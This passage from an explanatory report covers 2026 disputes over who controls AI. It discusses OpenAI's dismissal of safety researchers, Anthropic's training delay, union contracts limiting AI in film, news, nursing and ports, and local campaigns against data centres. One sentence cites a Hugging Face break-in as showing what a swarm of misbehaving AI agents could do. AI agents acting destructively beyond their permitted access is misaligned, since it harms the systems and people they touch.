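Three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, left OpenAI less willingly. On 1 October the company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies and the trust essential to its work (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

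Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and according to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done.

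Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about information while trying to make AI safer. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI would have fired anyone else for the same thing, which outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the researchers shared. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may affect what other employees tell outside evaluators, who need them to speak frankly. Employees who don't know which conversations could end their careers will probably say less.

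### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main phase of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on future models.

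It is tempting to credit the campaigners for a pause, or the employees who had spoken out, but several explanations fit the dates.

Amodei's own reasons for slowing down are technical. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in the week of Coxon's resignation, says that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. In November he said that the delay would give Anthropic time to protect the new model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was too slow.

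Staff pressure may have contributed. Anthropic had the highest share of signatories to the July letter, and a company that relies on its reputation for caution could not easily ignore Coxon and Hubinger. But Amodei had signed the letter too, six weeks before Coxon resigned, and Anthropic had already said it was putting safety before speed when the two conflicted. Its employees probably made a slowdown easier to carry out, and Coxon may have hastened the September essay. They are much less likely to have forced Amodei to change his mind.

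The case that outside protest led to the delay is even weaker. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that pressure on the industry had grown in recent months, and marchers had gone to Anthropic's offices in September. Yet Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the delay, which suggests he was not giving way to protesters.

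Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A law that slowed everyone might help the leader stay ahead, and a voluntary delay makes Anthropic's call for such a law more believable. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it already had the money from the sale. But Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown before the sale, so investors had been warned, and a delay that binds only Anthropic gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

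The six-week training delay could put Anthropic behind its competitors while barely slowing AI development overall. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days.

Most likely, Anthropic's leaders had come to believe in slowing down, for roughly the reasons they gave, and their staff and business strategy made it easier to act on that belief. January will be a better test of their motives. If a rival releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still extends the delay because its safety work is unfinished, commercial advantage will be a less convincing explanation.

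### Employees are not the public

Critics of staff activism can object that it merely transfers power from a few executives to a few thousand engineers, who are also unelected. The engineers are highly paid, live mostly in a handful of cities, and many own shares in the companies they criticise. When Google's employees made it leave Project Maven, they obstructed an elected government's programme, which many Americans would have supported. Karpf asks who should set the pace of AI development, and letting Anthropic's staff set it would be scarcely more democratic than letting Dario Amodei do so.

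One reply is that employees who refuse to work on a project aren't deciding for everyone whether it goes ahead. The Pentagon remained free to continue Project Maven, and it did. Another is that employees serve democracy best by giving other people the information they need to decide. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argued that democratic processes should set the pace of AI progress, and that they cannot work unless companies tell the public and policymakers much more about what they are building.

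That argument is a good defence of leaks, warnings and refusals. But it does not cover leading researchers who use their scarcity to veto agreements between their employers and the government, because they are then exercising power over the public's representatives. Mazo suggests laws that would give elected worker representatives seats on tech companies' boards. This would give employees more formal influence and make it harder to punish them for using it, but only employees would vote, so people outside the companies, such as nurses and farmers, would have no more say over AI than before.

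## Unions: strikes, contracts and demands on AI

Workers can win some control over AI without a leading researcher's scarce skills. Since 2023, screenwriters, actors, journalists, nurses and dockworkers have negotiated binding limits on how their employers use AI or other automation. The campaigns for a pause have not won any binding limits, but each limit the workers negotiated applies only to the employers that agreed to it.

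### How a contract gives workers control

Unlike a student walkout, a strike costs the employer money. Suppose a limit on AI would cost an employer $10 million over the life of a contract, and a strike would cost $1 million a day. If managers expect workers to hold out for more than ten days, accepting the limit is cheaper, perhaps before anyone walks out.

American unions usually promise not to strike while a contract lasts, and in return they get a way to enforce it. If the union thinks the employer has broken the contract, it files a complaint called a grievance. If the two sides can't settle it, a neutral arbitrator both have accepted hears the evidence and makes a decision that courts rarely overturn. The union monitors compliance itself, so enforcement doesn't depend on a busy regulator.

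The main weakness of union contracts is that they govern how an employer uses AI and seldom how a developer builds it. A hospital can promise its nurses that software won't overrule them, but it has no say in how OpenAI trains a model. Even a union inside an AI company would find it hard to bargain over how models are built, because US law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but generally lets them choose their own products.

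### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a union of about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023. It had asked the studios to keep AI from writing scripts, and they had offered a yearly meeting to discuss technology. After a strike that lasted 148 days, according to WGA (2023), the writers had a contract with detailed rules. WGA's summary lists four on AI:

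- AI can't write or rewrite a script, and AI-generated text doesn't count as source material.
- Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to.
- The company must tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids training AI on writers' work.

A writer who adapts a novel gets less credit, and often less money, than one who invents the story. Without the rule on source material, a studio could ask a chatbot for a rough story and pay a writer less to "adapt" it. The rule removes that saving, however good AI becomes at storytelling. Studios can still use AI in script development, but they must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers.

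The same contract set minimum numbers of writers. A season of 13 or more episodes needs at least six writers, unless one person writes every episode. This may protect more jobs than the AI rules do, because the minimum applies however much AI a studio uses. But no clause can make a studio order more programmes, and by 2026 the guild was reporting that there were fewer jobs because the industry had shrunk.

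Actors joined the writers on strike in July 2023. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike for 118 days and won its first protections on AI. These require studios to get an actor's informed consent and pay to use a digital replica, a computer-made copy of the actor's face or voice. The consent requirement protects extras less well than stars, because an extra who needs the day's work can't easily refuse.

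The writers' deal did not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts, as Good Morning America noted at the time, and this was its largest gap. The writers had asked for a ban but got only the right to keep arguing for one. Even a ban would have applied only to the studios, because the companies building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, had not signed the contract.

There is stronger evidence that the strikes produced these results than that most marches produced any. In under five months, the studios went from offering an annual meeting on AI to offering binding rules, and no new law or court ruling explains the change. But AI was only one of the writers' demands, so it is unclear how long they would have stayed on strike for the AI clauses alone.

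### The video-game performers

SAG-AFTRA members who provide voices and movements for video games were on strike for longer, more than ten months. The strike began on 26 July 2024 after talks broke down over AI, according to Movieguide's *SAG-AFTRA Video Game Strike Ends After Months of Contention Over This…*. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote In Favor Of Deal* reports that the union suspended it on 11 June 2025, when it had a tentative agreement.

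During its video game strike, SAG-AFTRA let members work on games whose makers accepted its terms. Within a few months, makers had signed agreements for 80 games, which the union took as proof that its AI rules were fair and achievable. The major studios held out for months afterwards, so the agreements can't have put overwhelming pressure on them. But they gave some performers an income and made it harder to claim that nobody could make a game under those rules.

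The final deal, which 95% of voters approved in July 2025, requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a performer's digital replica. Comics Beat also describes a right to suspend consent for new material during a strike. The strike in the example above cost the employer $1 million a day because work stopped. The right to suspend consent helps the union win future disputes, because an employer that could keep generating strikers' performances would lose less money and have less reason to settle.

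### The contracts of 2026

In April 2026 the screenwriters reached a new deal without a strike, after only weeks of talks. Fortune (2026) called the agreement a surprise. WGA (2026) reported that 4,282 members voted for it and 456 against.

The new contract keeps the 2023 rules and adds one about training. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay anything. AI clauses have to compete with other demands in the same contract, and WGA's summary shows that the guild used most of its bargaining strength on health care. The companies agreed to put an extra $280 million into the writers' health fund over four years.

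Actors also faced the newer problem of synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any particular person. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress". SAG-AFTRA was expected to demand that any production using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. Like the rule on source material, this "Tilly Tax" would have removed the financial reason to replace people. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider it, saying they were not yet using synthetic performers.

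A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play must notify the union and bargain with it. The producer must also show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one, which would require the actor's consent and pay. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human would have earned.

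The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty itself will deter producers. He expects each case to take about a month, which would complicate shooting schedules. The uncertainty may well deter producers at first, but one early decision in a producer's favour would show the others how to make their case and remove most of the deterrent. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the contract also puts new limits on digital replicas.

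Union leaders told the Associated Press (2026) that the provisions would keep the use of AI actors minimal. Actors approved the deal with 91.4% of the vote, but as RedShark News' *No more strikes?* points out, they gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030. Those four years are longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the start of these contracts. If AI actors become cheap and convincing in 2027, the union will have to rely on arbitrators.

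### What enforcement looks like

Journalists at Politico have shown that an AI clause can work. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before managers introduce AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering.

Politico introduced two AI tools without following the AI rules in its union contract. One published live summaries of political events, including the 2024 Democratic convention, on its home page, and the other wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. No editor checked the output of either. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that an arbitrator found Politico had broken the contract with both tools. The policy reports contained "glaring errors", a phrase also used in Ponsford's *Politico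 journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025). That week, journalists' unions across the US launched a campaign called News Not Slop to demand similar safeguards.

The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival" human accuracy and reliability. The word "yet" suggests a better tool might pass that test. The duties to give notice and to bargain don't depend on the tool's quality, so they should last longer.

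After more negotiation, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down the report writer and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union had filed its first grievances in August 2024, so the dispute about 60 days' notice took 21 months to settle. By then the convention and the election were long over. NewsGuild announced no damages. An employer that expects nothing worse than an order to stop may decide to break the rule anyway.

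Politico's journalists could see the AI tools on their own site, but a screenwriter given an outline may be unable to tell whether AI wrote it and has to trust the studio to disclose it. Clauses about hidden uses of AI will be harder to enforce unless unions also win the right to inspect records.

Some job losses don't break any contract clause. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports that a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical staff at Yale University complains of "passive automation", which reduces the workforce without mass layoffs. A ban on AI layoffs doesn't help if an employer leaves posts empty when people go, but a minimum staffing level, like the one in the screenwriters' contract, would.

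By September 2026, the Seattle Times had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but it had not agreed to its journalists' demand for a guarantee that AI would replace nobody in the newsroom. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026) describes a lunchtime picket where the journalists complained that copy editors and photographers had no such protection. A lunchtime picket costs the newspaper little, so it works mainly as a warning.

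### Nurses

In the largest strike of early 2026 with AI among its issues, about 15,000 nurses at three private hospital systems in New York City walked out on 12 January. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified contracts on 11 February, and those at NewYork-Presbyterian followed ten days later. The New York State Nurses Association's *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) says the new contracts contain safeguards against AI for the first time.

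More than 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals got these terms, which means at least 5,000 of them never went on strike. Nurses at all 12 had voted in December to give strike notice. At some hospitals the threat was apparently enough to win the terms, though managers there may also have been waiting to see what the larger hospitals would concede.

The nurses struck for more staff, protection from violence and secure health benefits as well as AI safeguards. NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses at first rejected a proposal that Fortune (2026) described as similar to the deals at the other hospitals, which already included AI protections, so AI was probably not why they stayed on strike. NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026) gives the AI safeguards one line in its list of gains, after wearable panic alarms and extra weapons detectors. How much the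 safeguards restrict a hospital will depend on their wording and on the grievances that nurses file.

Kaiser Permanente nurses in California who answer patients' calls for advice say that AI and workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient care worse, as Johnson reported in July (*Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient care worse*, 2026). On 1 September, Kaiser nurses across the state picketed over short staffing and AI, according to Vinasco (*Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*, 2026). The two complaints are connected because a hospital short of nurses has a strong reason to try software instead.

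### Ports and driverless vehicles

Dockworkers won strong protection against automation with a three-day strike. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts. They returned to work after a large pay offer and settled the dispute over automation in January 2025, a week before they could have walked out again. The contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and lets employers bring in partly automated cranes if they add dockworkers alongside them.

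What a union can win on AI depends heavily on where its members work. The video-game performers were on strike about a hundred times as long as the dockworkers. Closing a coast's ports holds up goods for thousands of other businesses within days, while a game that comes out six months late mostly hurts its publisher.

Drivers can't rely on bargaining in the same way, because the companies that run robotaxis don't employ the drivers they may replace. So the Teamsters, the main union of American truck drivers, have turned to government. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants a federal rule requiring a human safety driver in every robotaxi.

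### Data workers in Kenya

Data workers help to make AI models, but they are poorly placed to bargain over how developers build them because the developer is rarely their employer. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. If workers like these strike, they do so against the contractor, and the developer can take its business to another company or another country.

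One way Kenyan workers have tried to get round this is by organising across contractors. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for several technology companies voted in Nairobi to form a union of content moderators. The Data Labelers Association followed in 2025 and has grown quickly.

The other approach is to sue the company at the top of the contracting chain. Former Facebook moderators sued Meta, which owns Facebook, over their working conditions and dismissals. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that they did. The ruling let the cases go ahead without deciding who was right. It may still prove to be the workers' most valuable gain, because it makes it riskier for foreign companies to disclaim responsibility for their contractors' staff.

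So far the association has gained members and legal standing. There is no evidence that it has signed a contract with an AI developer that sets pay or limits exposure to disturbing material. An association can offer advice and publicity, but without a contract its members have no grievance process.

### Members and the public

Unions answer to their members, and what benefits members may not benefit anyone else. Employing extra dockworkers alongside automated cranes preserves jobs but may make shipping more expensive. A safety driver in every robotaxi would raise fares, and would do little for passengers if the car already drove more safely than a person. If studios do pay writers for using their scripts to train AI, audiences will not benefit from the payments.

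A simple test of a rule is whether it would still be worth having if every worker kept the same job and pay without it. Politico's human oversight rule passes, because subscribers were paying for reports with serious mistakes and oversight protects readers whoever the editor is. Rules that let a nurse overrule software probably pass, at least while the software makes errors that a nurse can catch. A requirement for a safety driver is harder to judge, and the answer should depend on crash records and change as they do.

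Some unions also campaign on matters outside their contracts. In August 2026 hundreds of nurses and their supporters stopped traffic in eight cities, from Palo Alto to Portland, Maine, to demand that hospitals and elected officials cut ties with the data company Palantir. According to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026), patients also took part. Nurses have their own reasons to distrust hospital software, but their demand to elected officials went beyond better contract terms.

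The more serious problem is that contracts can cover few people, since only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. The brief calls for Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. Even if the act passed, it would take years to change many workplaces.

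### From contracts to laws

Unions have been asking for several laws on AI, which can also protect workers who have no union. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, whose 63 member unions represent nearly 15 million workers, launched its Workers First Initiative on AI. The initiative sets out principles for employers and legislators, educates and mobilises members, and supports a task force that lobbies for state laws. The federation says it wants workers to share in the benefits of AI, and it has not called for a halt to AI. But Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, used language similar to PauseAI's at the launch, calling unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity".

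California is a natural place for unions to seek AI laws, because many AI companies have their headquarters there and unions help elect the Democrats who control the state government. Results have been mixed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law, supported by SAG-AFTRA, that voids some vaguely worded contracts for the use of a performer's digital replica. The law gives performers without a union some of the protections that actors won by striking.

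Newsom has been much less willing to restrict employers in general. In 2023 and 2024 he vetoed Teamsters-backed bills to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. In October 2025 he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. He objected that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools.

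California's unions increased pressure on Governor Newsom in February 2026. They had some leverage, since many people expected him to run for president and a Democrat would want union support. Yet he had already vetoed three bills that unions wanted, which suggests that he didn't expect them to abandon him over AI. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote but has not done so since about 1980.

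In April 2026, leaders of many of the country's biggest unions appeared in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* describes them attacking "AI oligarchs" and calling for rules that put people first. Shawn Fain, president of the car workers' union, has been pressing for a 32-hour week, which would let workers take their share of AI's gains as free time. Some of AI's supporters could accept this demand, since they predict shorter hours themselves.

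Sanders wanted the unions' help with a more drastic measure, a national moratorium on new data centres while policymakers assess their effects. The construction unions oppose it. Unlike a union contract, which limits what an employer may do with existing AI, a moratorium would limit the computing power available to build and run more of it.

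## Local campaigns against data centres

Members of the town and county boards that can refuse a data centre live nearby and can lose their seats by a few hundred votes. Residents therefore have more direct power over data centres than anyone outside the AI companies has over frontier models.

A fairly small crowd can be enough to influence local politics. In 2023 more than 500 people attended a council meeting on Amazon's planned data centre in Warrenton, Virginia, a town of about 10,000, and nearly 130 spoke against it. By the end of 2024 voters had removed every council member who supported the project, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. PauseAI's London march in February 2026 may have drawn fewer people than that meeting, and the marchers had no vote on who runs Google DeepMind.

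### From buying the land to building

A project depends on several decisions by different bodies, and residents have most influence in the middle of the process.

| Step | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buying land | The landowner and the developer | Very little, since the sale is private |
| Zoning | A planning commission advises, then elected members vote | Speak at hearings, sue, vote members out, or in some places force a referendum |
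| Power and water | Utilities and state regulators | Object to power lines, substations, water use and electricity rates |
| Tax breaks | Councils and state legislatures | Lobby against them or demand a public vote |
| Construction | Building and environmental officials | Report broken conditions, or sue |

Developers often arrange to buy land and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before they announce a project, so residents don't know there is anything to object to. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that anger over this secrecy has led some states to restrict the agreements.

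Zoning usually gives residents their best chance to stop a data centre. Zoning rules determine what can be built on each piece of land, and a data centre on farmland normally needs a change to them. Residents can win over the planning commission and still lose the deciding vote. In July 2024 the zoning commission in Fort Worth, Texas, narrowly voted against a $750 million data centre, but the city council approved the zoning two months later.

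If zoning rules already allow data centres on a site, the owner can build "by right", without asking elected officials to rezone it. The developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 after county staff and residents raised concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later it announced a smaller building on part of the same site that needed no rezoning.

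Residents can challenge a data centre's approval in court, but they usually have to show that officials broke the rules, not that the project is a bad idea. Opponents of the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion complex planned for Prince William County, Virginia, filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, but in August 2025 the court voided the rezoning because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing.

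Residents can also vote out officials who support a data centre. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two members of the port authority who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the next month.

A developer with the right zoning still needs electricity. Neighbours of Plaza 500, a data centre planned near Alexandria, Virginia, kept it off the county's agenda for more than a year, but the county gave it initial approval in September 2024. They then campaigned against the new substation and power lines it needed, which the state's utility regulator had to approve.

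Residents can also challenge tax breaks for data centres. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a group called Great Lakes Neighbors United collected signatures for an April 2026 ballot measure that would require voter approval for any tax increment financing district worth more than $10 million. Such a district uses the extra property tax from a development to pay for roads, pipes and other costs of building it. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that 66% voted yes. The rule covers future districts, so it came too late to stop the large campus already under construction in the city.

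### Four months in Peculiar

Residents can win quickly if they act before the zoning vote, as they did in Peculiar, a Missouri town of fewer than 6,000 people south of Kansas City. The developer Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data centre there called the Harper Road Technology Park. Diode's confidentiality agreements kept the plan secret at first.

Once residents found out, some formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar. They objected to the buildings' appearance, the noise and the effect on home values. Opposition was strong by June 2024. In August the Board of Aldermen, the town's elected council, sent the proposal back to the planning commission. On 3 October the commission announced an ordinance that would remove data centres from the town's zoning code from 17 October, leaving Diode with no category to apply under.

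The residents only had to persuade a handful of local officials, who had not yet given final approval and so could easily back out, without proving that the project was unlawful or dangerous. Data Center Watch mentions no shortage of money or electricity that would have stopped the project anyway, so the residents probably deserve most of the credit. The rule they won applied only to Peculiar, so Diode could still look for land in the next county.

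### How many projects have campaigners stopped?

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, which Fortune (2026) describes as an AI security consultancy. The project publishes free summaries and sells fuller reports on the political risks facing developers, so it has some commercial interest in showing that opposition matters. It gathers cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media.

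Data Center Watch calls a project blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. A project is delayed if opposition has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The first report, which covered about two years up to March 2025, found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Headlines added the two together. The share that campaigners had actually blocked was much smaller:

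18 ÷ 64 ≈ 28%

Even that is generous. One project, a $14 billion complex that the developer Tract planned in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, made up most of the blocked total. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one near Buckeye's airport three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so the first one still counts as blocked. Without it, the blocked share falls to about 6%:

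(18 − 14) ÷ 64 ≈ 6%

Campaigners blocked six of the 16 projects, a larger share than they blocked by dollar value. But some of the ten delayed projects had already won approval by the time the report came out. One in Santa Clara, California, was delayed by only five months.

Later totals are much larger.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
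| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Some of these periods overlap, so the rows can't be added up. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* also found that 66% of the protested projects it was tracking that quarter were blocked or delayed, but this figure doesn't cover projects that nobody protested against. For the whole of 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives a total of $152 billion in one place and $156 billion in another. Fortune (2026) cites the tracker's lead analyst, Miquel Vila, for the number of projects included in the 2025 total.

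The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated*. A later version of that summary, *Q1 2026*, omits both figures but still says the number more than doubled. By the second quarter there were 843 groups, in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Growth in the number of groups had almost stopped, and the number of disrupted projects had fallen by 40%. One quarter is too little to show that the movement has peaked, especially since developers may have begun to avoid places where they expected opposition.

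Only the first free summary separates blocked projects from delayed ones. Fortune reports that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that developers dropped more than 20 projects in the first quarter of 2026. Compared with Data Center Watch's totals, these figures suggest that about half of the projects were blocked in 2025 and a little over a quarter in early 2026. These shares are rough because the cancellations may come from a different count.

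The largest US technology companies planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for data centres, according to Fortune (2026). In the first half of the year, opposition disrupted projects worth $198 billion. If 28% of that was blocked, as in the early count, the blocked projects would be worth about $55 billion, or 8% of the year's planned spending. This share probably overstates the campaigns' effect, since a project's value covers several years of spending and some of the blocked projects will have moved elsewhere.

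Protesters also get credit for delays that would have happened without them. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone is too simple, because permits, power supply and the market matter too. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 will be late, and names trouble getting electricity as a big reason alongside resistance.

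### Where a blocked project goes

A developer that loses a site keeps its customers and money and can reuse much of the design elsewhere. The town of Chesterton, Indiana, defeated a proposal for a $1.3 billion data centre in June 2024. The developer, Provident Realty Advisors, soon proposed another in neighbouring Burns Harbor. Residents fought it all summer, and in October Provident withdrew that plan too, saying it would come back with changes.

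Some towns have passed moratoriums after developers approached places nearby. In June 2026 the city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal when it passed a six-month moratorium in August, but developers had approached its neighbours. Each new ban makes the remaining towns more attractive to developers, which gives those towns a reason to pass their own.

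Moving a project to another site is hard because few sites have enough power, and a year's delay is expensive when companies are racing each other. But so far developers have found enough sites for construction to keep growing. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that data centre construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, the same months in which Data Center Watch counted 120 disrupted projects. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market for construction. Virginia has some of the best-organised opposition in the country, which may have helped to push developers south, though Northern Virginia is also short of power. Vincent adds that local approval has joined power and fibre-optic cable as a constraint on where companies can build. Only 1.4% of the space in the main markets was vacant, so any lost site makes the shortage slightly worse.

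### Moratoria

A moratorium covers every project in an area, so residents don't have to fight them one at a time. It also gives officials time to write rules. In the first quarter of 2026, legislators in 14 states introduced bills for statewide moratoria. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted bills in 11 states, with proposed pauses of three months to four years.

Maine came close to having the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. In April its legislature voted to pause permits for those that draw 20 megawatts or more, roughly what 16,000 American homes use on average. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. According to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, she said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support. Jay had lost its paper mill and wanted the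 investment. The moratorium would have shifted some control over data centres from Jay's residents to the state legislature. Mills did sign a separate law that bars data centres from state tax incentives.

New York's legislature then passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). On 14 July she signed an executive order that stops the state from issuing environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for up to a year. *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (ABC11, 2026) calls the order the country's first statewide moratorium.

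Hochul's order seems designed to let construction resume on better terms. In her press release, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, she promises rules to keep households from paying for new power lines and a scheme to bring host communities millions of dollars from new development. She also wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for large data centres. If the state finishes its rules on time, developers could apply again by summer 2027.

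Republicans have acted too. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections. In the early Data Center Watch report, 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large data centres in their districts were Republicans. The Republicans tended to object to tax breaks, while Democrats were more likely to talk about the environment. Both worried about strain on the electricity grid.

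Local moratoria vary widely in length. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, chose 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, which is worried about its water supply, paused data centres until 2031. A moratorium passed when nobody has proposed a data centre, as in Independence County, may keep developers away, but it shouldn't count as a blocked project.

### What voters decided

After Mills's veto, more campaigners turned to ballot measures, which a governor can't veto in the same way. MultiState notes that 23 states let citizens put measures on the statewide ballot, and that campaigners in Ohio were seeking to ban data centres that need 25 megawatts or more.

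In June 2026 Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, voted by 86% to 14% for a permanent ban on data centres. Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, reports that the ban would be California's first and that the organisers hoped other cities would copy it. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) says the ban stopped at least one project that was almost ready for construction, but that protests against data centres rarely succeed. Data Center Watch's 66% does not necessarily contradict this, because most of the projects behind that figure may only have been delayed.

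On 3 November voters in 41 local contests across the country had a say on data centres, and they favoured limits in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the details:

- Voters passed five complete bans and 12 partial ones, some of which cover only large data centres.
- They passed three six-month moratoria, all in Maine.
- They approved seven other measures against data centres or in favour of controls on them. One, in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.
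- They rejected all 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio.
- The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement to review certain large developments.

Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding questions, and the other 32 could change what a developer is allowed to do. Ohio held 21 of the 41, so the results reflect opinion there better than national opinion. Places where nobody minds data centres are also unlikely to vote on them, but that can't easily explain why every measure in favour of data centres lost. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, will decide three more measures in December.

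Voters decide ballot measures directly, and the measures are binding if they are worded that way. This makes them the clearest case of public control in any of the campaigns so far. But a ban applies equally to a data centre that trains frontier models and one that stores hospital records, and later councils may have trouble revising it if circumstances change.

### Google in Cerrillos

Residents outside the United States have used similar methods. Google planned a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, and received its environmental permit in 2020. Chile was in a long drought, and the cooling system would have been allowed to use 169 litres of water a second. A local group called MOSACAT campaigned against the project, and opponents of the data centre challenged the permit in an environmental court.

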